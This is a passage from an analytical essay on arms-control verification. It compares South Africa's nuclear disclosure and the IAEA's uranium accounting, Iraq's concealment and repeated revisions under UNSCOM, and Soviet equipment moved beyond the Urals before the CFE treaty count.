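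South Africa had long faced this assurance dilemma, described in the previous section. In 1977, after a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, American diplomats threatened serious consequences and South Africa promised not to test. Its leaders still expected sanctions to continue, because other governments were also punishing the country for apartheid. Andre Buys, who worked on the nuclear programme, said of the choice, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." The United States formally linked the nuclear issue to apartheid in its Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which banned nuclear trade until South Africa signed the NPT and set political conditions for lifting the wider sanctions.

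De Klerk met the last of those political conditions in June 1991, and President Bush lifted the act's sanctions on 10 July, the day South Africa joined the treaty. A large part of the reward had therefore arrived 20 months before the admission. In the declare-or-hide rule of the previous section, the value of keeping weapons, $V$, was now zero, and much of the reward no longer depended on disclosure. Treating all of it as already paid, the condition for honesty reduces to

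$pF \ge qE$

Here $p$ is the chance that inspectors discover the secret, $F$ is the penalty if they do, $q$ is the chance that others punish a voluntary admission, and $E$ is the resulting loss. An admission made sense only once the risk of being found out was greater than the risk of admitting it. There is no record of officials making this calculation, but it fits what they did.

### Why they gave up the secret

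The early inspections were much gentler than officials had feared. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf said. The nuclear scientist Nic von Wielligh, whom Pauly quotes, remembered the initial report lying on the table "like the corpse with a dagger in its back" while everyone looked away.

Stumpf's remark seems inconsistent with the answers inspectors got when they did ask. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a visit to Vastrap, a Kalahari site that the agency had itself identified. Inspectors found a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, and officials told them that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. This was almost certainly the shed that, according to Pabian's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), engineers had built in 1988 over one of the two nuclear test shafts. Armscor said the shed was meant to "minimize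 the risk of detection". The air force may well have stored things there, but the officials' answer did not mention the shaft.

Meanwhile, the quantity of uranium South Africa had declared was making the secret harder to keep. In the PNNL conversation, former team leader Demetrius Perricos recalled that the amount was far more than the country could have needed to fuel its research reactor. Perricos was relieved when de Klerk confessed, because otherwise the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves.

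The government also faced political pressure at home. Members of the African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win the coming election, argued that joining the NPT was not enough. According to Pabian, newspapers in late 1992 reported fears that an ANC government might pass leftover weapons uranium to Libya, Cuba, Iran or the Palestine Liberation Organization. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the inspection team, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the outgoing government wanted outside confirmation that it had dismantled the programme and moved all the material to peaceful use.

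Even then, officials did not disclose everything. On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the speech. According to South African History Online, they destroyed about 12,000 documents during the dismantling.

### Balancing the uranium

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. By September 1993, inspectors had made 22 missions and carried out more than 150 site inspections. The central question was whether the plants had made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa declared, because it could have hidden some of the excess.

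To answer this, inspectors used a form of reconciliation. An enrichment plant doesn't create uranium-235; it sorts what comes in. Some goes into the enriched product, some stays in the depleted uranium left over, called tails, and some is lost in the equipment or the waste. The amount unaccounted for is therefore

$U_{missing} = U_{feed} - U_{product} - U_{tails} - U_{losses}$

with each term measured in kilograms of uranium-235.

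The difficulty lay in the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Stumpf explains that more than 270 cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. The plant's managers had thought the tails nearly worthless, so they had never mixed the contents evenly or analysed them as accurately as inspectors later needed. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, and its records put 300 in the product and 700 in the tails. If the tails figure is 5 per cent too high, about 35 kilograms could be missing even though the records balance. If it is 5 per cent too low, an honest plant will seem to have lost about the same amount. Either error is larger than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

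When the inspectors calculated the real balances in 1992, they found apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants and suspected that poor accounting was the cause. The IAEA noted, for example, that managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to measure the material inside the equipment. The inspectors reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, which was weaker than saying it was complete.

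The inspectors could also test the declaration by using the operating records of the pilot plant, which had made the weapons uranium, to estimate how much it could have produced. The records showed which stages had run and when, what went in and came out, and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant used. They also showed a long break after August 1979, when a chemical reaction inside the plant stopped production. South Africa first offered only some of these records. After the inspectors said these were not enough, they also got accounting records, import figures and the plants' own estimates of missing material.

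The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors used hand calculators to reconstruct the history of 15 years of operations. To check for forgery, they had laboratories in several countries date the paper and ink in samples of the records, and the laboratories all reached the same result. One inspector told the PNNL group that the record-keepers' personal quirks were also too consistent to fake.

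By September 1993, further work on the records had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The IAEA judged that the remaining difference was within normal uncertainty and that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. The discrepancy at the other plant, which made low-enriched reactor fuel, was still unresolved, and inspectors had given it lower priority.

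Some of the uranium-235 was probably in thousands of drums of waste, whose contents the corporation had estimated from averages. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that work on some of the enriched waste continued until 2012. The delay may also have had a legal cause. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), Olli Heinonen explains that the 2010 conclusion covered states with both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which widens inspectors' powers. South Africa did not adopt the protocol until 2002.

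### Checking bombs that no longer existed

After de Klerk's speech, inspectors also had to establish whether South Africa had really built six bombs and dismantled them all. They visited the Circle for the first time the next day, although South Africa had let them go wherever they asked since 1991. According to Pauly, American intelligence seems never to have known about the site.

Armscor had kept a log of the numbered parts in each bomb, and it still had some of the parts, many of them damaged. The inspectors found that the numbers on these parts matched the build logs and the handwritten lists from the dismantling. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague, who could make out the Afrikaans, spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers. Kelley was the only team member cleared to examine the weapon designs, and that part of the work took about 30 person-days in the field.

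Both the logs and the parts came from South Africa, so comparing them could not alone rule out another bomb that Armscor had never logged. The uranium accounts were stronger evidence, because the core of an unlogged bomb would have needed uranium that appeared in neither the accounts nor the estimate of what the plant could have made. Inspectors audited the transfers between Armscor and the corporation and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned.

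Outside the uranium cores, there was much that inspectors could not check. Neither Armscor nor the corporation had recorded how much natural or depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because both regarded it as ordinary metal, so inspectors could weigh what came back but had nothing to compare it with. The IAEA reported "no indication" that substantial amounts were unaccounted for. Without records that is weak reassurance, although neither material could have served as the core of such a bomb. No records showed how workers had dismantled the demonstration bomb or the experimental models. Because officials had burned or shredded most of the design papers, nobody could compare a full set of drawings with the remaining parts or prove that no copies survived.

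By agreement, inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or about the military systems for delivering the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the inspectors from reaching a conclusion. South Africa let American personnel destroy much of its missile capability under a separate arrangement, with no international verification.

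The chemical and biological weapons programmes received no comparable scrutiny. South Africa ended its chemical programme before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, and no international inspectors verified the dismantling. In the 1980s it had also developed, and reportedly used, biological weapons, although it had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. A full account of that programme would therefore have revealed a treaty violation, whereas admitting to the nuclear weapons revealed no breach of the NPT. The account would also have been harder to verify, because inspectors can estimate the maximum number of uranium bombs from the amount of uranium a plant enriched, but someone can grow a new stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

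### A model case, with gaps

According to Van Wyk (2023), South Africa has been known since the early 1990s as a "poster child" for nuclear disarmament. The inspections support that reputation. South Africa granted every request for a visit, even to places outside the weapons programme, and gave the IAEA a standing invitation to return. Kelley found its statements about the weapons true as far as anyone could determine. Other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection, whereas the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from Libya.

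But most of this cooperation on weapons came after South Africa's confession in March 1993. Before then, it was open about its uranium but misleading about its past. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that it kept no significant stock of weapons uranium. There is less evidence about what happened to its designs, skills and foreign contacts. Kelley reports that in 1993 the Circle was making magnets of a size and strength used in uranium centrifuges, and that this work may have helped the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which counting South Africa's own uranium could not confirm or rule out.

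Some analysts thought a double flash over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979 was a South African nuclear test. Stumpf denied that South Africa was involved and said that the first bomb received its uranium core only that November. The uranium accounts support his denial, since a test would have used up a core.

A new team could not repeat the 1993 investigation. The inspectors had recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings and, after three months, the archive records, so that nobody could use them to rebuild the weapons. Perricos remembered trucks taking the papers into the desert, where the team burned them. The IAEA kept its own notes and photographs in Vienna and did not share them with member states. By 2004 it could find almost none of them. Staff found some in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed those the following year.

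## Iraq under UNSCOM: a rushed declaration and repeated revisions, 1991–2003

Iraq secretly destroyed most of the banned weapons it had hidden. Unlike South Africa, which also dismantled its bombs in secret, Iraq did not keep enough records to satisfy inspectors afterwards. For the next twelve years it could not prove the weapons were gone, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove them.

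### Fifteen days to declare everything

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations cut off Iraq's trade, and an American-led coalition drove its army out the following February. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April, set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, its nuclear weapons programme and the means of making any of them.

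The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of every banned item. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan for inspection and destruction, and the work was to finish within 45 days of the Council's approval. On this schedule, if the Council had approved the plan at once, Iraq would have been free of banned weapons by early July 1991. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the resolution created to deal with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, was still at work in December 1998. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

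Sanctions relief was to come in two parts. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again only once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step, and any of the five permanent members could block that agreement. Paragraph 21, which was more flexible, required the Council to review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days and decide whether to "reduce or lift" it in light of Iraq's behaviour. The Council could therefore have eased restrictions on Iraq's imports in stages, but Iraq could not pay for much without selling oil. Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* notes that before the war Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

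### What Iraq declared and what it kept

Iraq delivered its baseline declaration on time, on 18 April 1991. In *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*, Butler (1998), then UNSCOM's chairman, compared the declaration with what Iraq had withheld. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Item | Declared | Kept back | Share kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
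| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
| Missile warheads for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | None | All | 100% |

By Iraq's own later account, the biological weapons included 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, along with several thousand litres of agent in storage.

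Iraq concealed weapons deliberately, and a longer declaration window would not have changed that. An honest government that had just lost a war might easily have miscounted its shells in fifteen days, but Iraq's errors were too systematic to be explained by haste. UNSCOM's report of January 1999, circulated as Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), describes how a high-level committee decided to surrender mainly the least modern weapons and keep the means of production. Al-Atheer, a centre for designing nuclear weapons, received orders to move its documents, alter its buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse for inspections.

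The deadline may also have done harm because the declaration was due before the first inspectors arrived in May, so Iraq had to commit to a story before it knew how good they would be. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." According to a CIA review that Pauly quotes, Iraqi leaders expected both the inspections and the sanctions to end quickly. In terms of the declare-or-hide rule, they had set $p$, the chance of detection, far too low.

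In May 1991 Iraq accepted, under pressure, inspections without notice at any site, declared or not. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, calls these the most intrusive inspection powers any international body had yet used. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, also recounts how an informant helped the IAEA identify large saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American analysts of overhead images as electromagnets for enriching uranium. On 28 June inspectors photographed undeclared nuclear equipment at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, while Iraqi officials kept them from reaching it.

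### Destruction without witnesses

Two days later, Iraq formed a committee under Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, to decide what to do with everything it had hidden. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), the text of an UNSCOM briefing, the committee decided to declare a nuclear programme to the inspectors, which Iraq did on 7 July, and to destroy much of the rest in secret.

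That month UNSCOM was supervising the destruction of the 48 missiles Iraq had declared. Iraq could have turned over the other 85 as well, but its soldiers blew them up in the desert in July and October and buried the pieces. Workers melted down other equipment or threw it into rivers and canals. Iraq later told the Security Council that it had done all this "entirely unrecorded", because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

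The CIA later judged that Iraq destroyed the hidden missiles to make its false April declaration true after the fact. Once they were gone, a list of 48 would be complete, and inspectors would have nothing to find. This would work only if nobody learned that there had been more than 48. Records of the destruction would have revealed that, so Iraq had a reason to keep none.

Iraq did not destroy everything. Soldiers took tools and components for making missile engines to a Special Republican Guard officer's villa, where the equipment stayed until March 1992. UNSCOM also concluded that at least three missiles survived the summer of 1991.

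In March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of undeclared weapons, Iraq admitted that it had kept a large part of its arsenal and said it had since destroyed those weapons. Iraq could have used this admission to start again with a correct baseline, but it was still denying its biological weapons and tampered with the evidence to protect that denial. It said it had destroyed 45 chemical warheads and showed inspectors a site where they counted 43 nose cones. About 25 of these came from ordinary warheads that Iraqi workers had planted there in place of biological ones.

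### How hidden weapons became an absence nobody could prove

Once Iraq had destroyed the weapons, it could offer only evidence of their destruction, which was good for some weapons and almost worthless for others.

The imported missiles were the easiest to check. Iraq had bought 819. It said that it had fired or otherwise used up 8 before 1980, 516 in its war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48, and Iraq claimed to have destroyed the last 85 itself. These figures add up to 819, but that was weak evidence because Iraq had supplied most of them. However, the foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its own delivery data and the serial numbers of the engines. Teams dug up the remains in 1996 and 1997 and identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members accepted that 817 of the 819 were accounted for. UNSCOM could reconcile the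 figures even without Iraqi records because the supplier had its own records and the destroyed engines left identifiable remains.

Iraq had also begun to make its own missiles, and no foreign supplier had a list of those. A 1995 inventory listed seven that the army had in 1991. Inspectors found no trace of them among thousands of recovered fragments. Iraq said that they were training missiles and that it had secretly removed the pieces.

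Butler describes how inspectors tried to account for the engine parts. Iraq said it had blown up an estimated 100 tonnes of material at Al Alam, near Tikrit, but inspectors could find only 12. Iraq then explained that workers had dug up the rest in the spring of 1992 and melted it. The ingots from this and other melting should have weighed about 200 tonnes, but inspectors could verify only 50. Iraq then said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals. All of this may have been true, but Iraq gave each new explanation only after inspectors could not confirm the previous one, and each time it said the evidence was somewhere harder to search.

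Aerial photographs sometimes disproved Iraq's account without showing what had actually happened. For years Iraq said it had destroyed some of its mobile launchers in July 1991, and it showed inspectors the site, but old photographs showed that nothing had happened there that month. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991. The launchers were gone, so by then the false date had gained Iraq nothing, except perhaps by hiding that it had kept them for three more months. UNSCOM now had to consider what else the false date might have concealed.

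Chemical munitions were harder to account for, because there were so many and melted shells look much alike. UNSCOM's chemical accounts, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, cover 29,662 munitions that Iraq claimed to have destroyed on its own. Inspectors accepted the destruction of about 13,660, although the explosions had left too little to count. They could not account for 15,900 unfilled munitions that Iraq said it had melted, or for about 100 that it said had held biological agents. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, a public investigation of the 2003 war, attributes most of this gap to the secret destruction.

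Iraq also reported losing 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent after the war, and argued that they were no cause for concern because the agent would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells at a former storage site, and the mustard in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

Even the number of chemical bombs Iraq should have had in 1991 was uncertain, because it depended on how many Iraq had dropped on Iran in the 1980s. In July 1998 an inspector found a document with those numbers at the air force headquarters, but Iraqi officials took it away. From the team's notes, UNSCOM worked out that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it claimed. Excavating destruction sites could therefore no longer settle how many bombs were unaccounted for, though the discrepancy does not show that those 6,000 bombs still existed in 1991.

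UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological weapons because Iraq had handed over a production record for only one year and no records of storage, filling or destruction. Inspectors could estimate output only from equipment capacity and the supply of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq could easily have made far more agent than it declared.

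### The biological admission and Kamil's defection

Growth medium also exposed the programme. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said hospitals had needed it for diagnosis, and supported the claim with forged import papers and fake receipts from health departments.

By the spring of 1995 Iraq and UNSCOM were close to a bargain. UNSCOM was considering moving the missile and chemical cases from investigation to routine monitoring. *Iraq Concealment* describes an implicit understanding that Aziz would reveal something about biological weapons if UNSCOM's June report was favourable enough. In a recorded meeting that May, Aziz told Saddam that an admission would help France and Russia argue for sanctions relief. Kamil favoured saying nothing about loading biological agents into weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had produced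 biological agents on a large scale, but denied ever putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a "full, final and complete disclosure" on 4 August.

Three days later Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. An official in Baghdad quickly listed what Kamil knew and whether Iraq had declared it. By 17 August Iraq had admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and the disclosure of 4 August was void. The next day an Iraqi security officer hinted that inspectors should visit Kamil's chicken farm, where they found about 150 crates of documents. Iraq blamed all the concealment on Kamil, who later returned to Iraq and was killed.

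The declare-or-hide rule fits this sequence fairly well. As in South Africa, $V$ was close to zero once most of the weapons were gone, but here the reward had yet to arrive. The condition for honesty about the past becomes

$p \ge \dfrac{qE}{aR+F}$

where $q$ is again the chance that others punish an admission and $a$ the chance that the reward arrives. With $R=F=6$ and $E=10$ as before, and $q$ at 0.5, a government that fully trusts the promise should confess if it thinks the chance of exposure is at least 0.42. If it has no trust in the promise, the figure is 0.83. When Kamil defected, the chance of exposure for anything he knew about rose to nearly 1.

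The confession did Iraq little good. The documents had obvious gaps, with nothing from the defence ministry, and aerial photographs showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the inspectors came. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had sorted the papers and kept the important ones. In a 2004 review, with access to captured files and Iraqi witnesses, the CIA judged instead that the handover was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995. UNSCOM's suspicion was still reasonable at the time. In November 1995 it exposed a secret Iraqi effort to import missile guidance parts, and until 1996 Iraq was moving containers around Baghdad that held glass equipment for making chemical weapons.

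The defection also reduced the value of all the searches that had found nothing. Suppose inspectors start from even odds that a state is hiding weapons and make five fruitless searches, each of which they believe had a 30 per cent chance of success. The probability that it is hiding something falls to

$\dfrac{0.7^5}{1+0.7^5} \approx 0.14$

Then a defector shows the inspectors how thoroughly the state had deceived them, and they realise that each search had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden weapon. When the chance of a search missing the weapon is changed from 0.7 to 0.95, the probability that the weapon exists goes back up to 0.44, although nobody has found one. UNSCOM similarly learned that Iraq had run a large deception for four years without its noticing, and it withdrew favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

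Each truthful admission therefore also showed inspectors how well Iraq had lied. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post that quotes Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had then admitted having it, the inspectors would only have asked what else was missing. Time magazine summarized the CIA's explanation of its own mistake similarly, saying the agency believed Saddam was still lying about having weapons because he had lied about it before.

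### The breakdown of 1998 and the war

After the defection, UNSCOM investigated the concealment itself. It believed the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard had moved and guarded the hidden material, so it asked to search their offices and bases. Iraq blocked or delayed many of these visits, and in 1997 it barred inspectors from what it called presidential sites. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special procedures for those sites in February 1998, and inspectors visited them that spring without incident.

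In August 1998 Iraq told UNSCOM to either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that Iraq had disarmed. UNSCOM replied that this reversed the burden of proof, because Iraq controlled the information. Both positions had some merit, since inspectors could not certify the destruction of weapons on the word of a government that had misled them so often, and Iraq could not produce records it had never made. UNSCOM did not believe Iraq's claim that the records were missing, because Iraq had said the same before August 1995 and then produced 150 crates of them.

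Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August 1998. Inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began several days of air strikes. A UN panel reported the following March that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", according to *Iraq*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the inspections.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under American threats of war. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and witnesses for the inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no active programmes, but over the following years they recovered several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s. Even a fully cooperative Iraq would therefore probably have failed to give a complete account.

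### Why Iraq did not tell the truth sooner

The false declaration of April 1991 is the easiest part to explain, because Iraq later acknowledged that it had limited its disclosures to keep weapons and the ability to make them. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam at first ordered the enrichment work to resume. By 1993 Obeidi saw the deceptions more as a reaction to foreign pressure than as a way to preserve the programme. Historians disagree mainly about the years after the weapons were destroyed, when Iraq was still suffering enormously because of them.

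One explanation, the "deterrence by doubt" of Baliga and Sjöström's model, is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still be armed. The best evidence comes from Saddam himself. In captivity, he told an FBI interviewer that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents. But he was by then a defeated leader explaining a disaster, and a deliberate bluff made him look better than a failed cover-up. Pauly found no new support for the theory in the captured Iraqi records. The theory also fits badly with Iraq's conduct before 1995, when it forged hospital receipts to hide its growth medium. A government that wanted to be suspected of having biological weapons would not have done that. The theory is most plausible for 1998 to 2002, when there were no inspectors in the country and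 ambiguity did Saddam little additional harm.

The confrontations of 1996 to 1998 make more sense as an effort to protect Saddam's security services. The organisations that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam, and an inspector looking for documents in their offices could learn how they worked and where he was likely to be. The United States openly wanted him gone, and in early 1999 news reports alleged that it had used the inspections to collect intelligence. UNSCOM itself wrote that friction over such sites was "in some ways understandable". Iraq opened the presidential sites once Annan had agreed special procedures, which also suggests that it was not hiding weapons in them. The confrontations illustrate the trade-off between access and security in Coe and Vaynman's model. Protecting the security services does not explain the lies of 1991, or why Iraqi officials seized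 a ten-year-old record of bomb use at the air force headquarters.

Braut-Hegghammer focuses on how the Iraqi state worked internally. In her account, the leadership faced a "cheater's dilemma" from 1991 to 2003, because neither revealing more nor continuing to deny seemed likely to end the sanctions. Officials made this worse because they feared Saddam and didn't always know the truth. He had punished people for lesser offences than an unwelcome disclosure, and subordinates feared that he would be angry even about admissions he had authorised. UNSCOM found Iraqi officials confused about how many warheads had held which agent, and after Kamil fled, senior leaders were unsure what he could reveal. This account explains better than any other theory why Iraq's answers were still inconsistent after August 1995, even though orders had gone out to release information. It is less useful for explaining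 the decisions of 1991, which the leadership made and officials carried out efficiently.

Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, Saddam held back because he came to believe that the sanctions would continue whatever he did, which is an example of the assurance dilemma. Saddam taped his meetings, so the evidence is unusually direct. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given up all his weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later described the choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before inspectors left in 1998, he told colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He had no obvious reason to lie to them, which also counts against the view that he was being deliberately ambiguous.

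The tapes record what Saddam believed, and he was not always right. When he complained in August 1991, Iraq still had the missile tools in the officer's villa and launchers that it would not destroy until October. The sanctioning states were withholding relief from a government that was cheating. Pauly considers his explanation strongest between 1993 and 1998, after Saddam had given up hope of preserving the programmes and before American law made removing him official policy. He concedes that it fails for November 2002, when Saddam readmitted inspectors although he had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Fear of invasion is the more likely cause of that decision.

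### Whether easing the sanctions in steps would have helped

By 1994 members of the Security Council disagreed about how to reward Iraq for disarming. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm completely before the Council eased the oil ban at all under paragraph 22. According to Pauly, France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance.

This would probably have made no difference in April 1991. Iraq was hiding weapons then because it wanted to keep them and thought it could, not out of despair over the sanctions, from which it expected early relief.

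A better opportunity to reward cooperation came in November 1993, when Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories after refusing for two years. Its leaders hoped that the sanctions would end at once, but they stayed in place. The following autumn, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to press for their removal. Monitoring was worth rewarding because Iraq could still deliver it and inspectors could check whether it had. UNSCOM later installed cameras and eventually listed more than 300 sites. A reward for accepting cameras would not have depended on proving what had happened in the desert in July 1991. Paragraph 21 already allowed the Council to relax the ban on sales to Iraq.

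The American and British objection was also serious. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq was still denying its biological programme and secretly trying to copy missile gyroscopes, so lifting a sanction would have rewarded a state that was breaking the agreement. Restoring the sanction would have been hard, because it needed a new Security Council resolution, which France or Russia could veto.

The 1995 bargain came closest to testing stepwise rewards for disclosure. The prospect of progress on the missile and chemical cases helped persuade Iraq to admit, after four years of denial, that it had produced biological agents. But Iraq admitted roughly what UNSCOM could already infer and lied about the rest. Such rewards might have brought partial admissions sooner, but inspectors also needed a source like Kamil to get the whole truth.

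Partial relief did not always tempt Saddam. In April 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days to buy food and medicine, with the proceeds held in a UN-controlled account. Iraq took more than a year to accept, and in July 1995 it threatened to end all cooperation unless the sanctions ended completely. The offer was a humanitarian measure, not a reward for disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how Saddam would have responded to a reward for each step.

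France and Russia also could not deliver such a reward, because any easing of the sanctions needed American consent. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor at UNSCOM, later said that his strategy depended on a credible promise to lift the sanctions, and that American leaders could not keep one for political reasons. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. From then on, Saddam therefore had little reason to value a French or Russian offer.

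## Soviet arms: equipment moved before the count, and the START data exchanges

In November 1990, the Soviet Union reported how many weapons it had in Europe, after moving tens of thousands beyond the Ural Mountains, where it did not have to report them. The following year it signed START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Moving weapons this way would have achieved much less under START, because both sides had to keep reporting where their missiles were.

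### Tanks beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. Both alliances had the same ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each, and had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy or convert any excess.

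The count date was the day of signature, 19 November. Each country had to eliminate any tanks it had in the area that day above its limit, so every tank moved across the Urals beforehand was one fewer to eliminate. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks and could keep 13,150, which left about 7,500 to eliminate. If the count had used the 41,580 tanks the country had in the area in July 1988, the figure would have been about 28,400.

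Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the area had fallen by about 78,000 since July 1988. James Baker, the American secretary of state, relayed the Soviet explanation in written answers in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*. The Soviet Union said it had moved 57,300 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals before signature, destroyed another 10,900, and modified 8,900 armoured personnel carriers so that they no longer counted. These figures total 77,100, which roughly matches the decline.

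The modification was small. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, it essentially meant removing the seats from one side of the vehicle and welding in ammunition racks, so it could carry fewer troops.

Avoiding the treaty was only one reason for the transfers. In *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also pointed to unilateral Soviet cuts and agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced the first withdrawals in December 1988, three months before the treaty negotiations began. But the committee concluded that the Soviet military had also wanted to save equipment from destruction. American officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 items under the treaty, but the committee now expected it to destroy about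 23,000.

The transfers did not break the treaty. Baker called them "not illegal", though they had greatly reduced what the Soviet Union would have to destroy. They were not secret either. The Soviet foreign minister had sent Baker detailed figures in October 1990, and the chief of the Soviet general staff had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference.

The United States had also taken tanks out of Europe before the count, sending 616 to its own forces in the Gulf and giving 220 to allies there. But it promised that NATO's required cuts would be calculated as if all 836 had still been in Europe on 19 November. The Soviet Union could have made the same promise about its 57,300 items, but it would have given up far more.

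An earlier count date would have removed the incentive to move equipment during the talks, but it would also have penalised the Soviet Union for withdrawals that NATO wanted. The Soviet military might then have resisted the treaty even harder. The Senate committee thought the only practical alternative was to finish the negotiations sooner. Baker doubted that even this would have prevented the transfers, since they had begun before the talks.

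Moving equipment also reduced the number of inspections. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Inspections and Verification*, the inspection quota for the first 120 days was 20 per cent of the units and sites a country declared. In October 1990 a Soviet negotiator had told other delegations to expect about 1,600 units and sites, which would have meant 320 inspections. The Soviet Union declared fewer than 1,000, and Baker expected about 180 inspections. Another American official pointed out that each remaining site would probably hold more equipment, so inspectors would see more on each visit.

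### What the Soviet Union got wrong

The declaration did contain false figures. American officials at first thought it had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items. Much of that gap disappeared once analysts accounted for the transfers, but some equipment had not left in time. The acting director of central intelligence testified in July 1991 that some weapons had reached their destinations east of the Urals only a month or so after signature, and that others the Soviet Union claimed to have eliminated were still in the treaty area.

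A tank on a train west of the Urals on 19 November should have been counted, even if it crossed the mountains the next morning. Omitting it lowered the declared total just as moving it east a week earlier would have, but also made the declaration incorrect.

Estimates of the number of such items vary widely. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, told senators that the Soviet Union had failed to declare about 800 aircraft and a similar number of ground weapons. He thought that more items, "in the very low thousands", had probably not left or been destroyed in time. One member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in additional views attached to its report, put the total at about 18,000, which would have raised the Soviet Union's required cuts from 19,670 items to 37,670. The testimony the senator quotes supports only a smaller total, perhaps 4,000.

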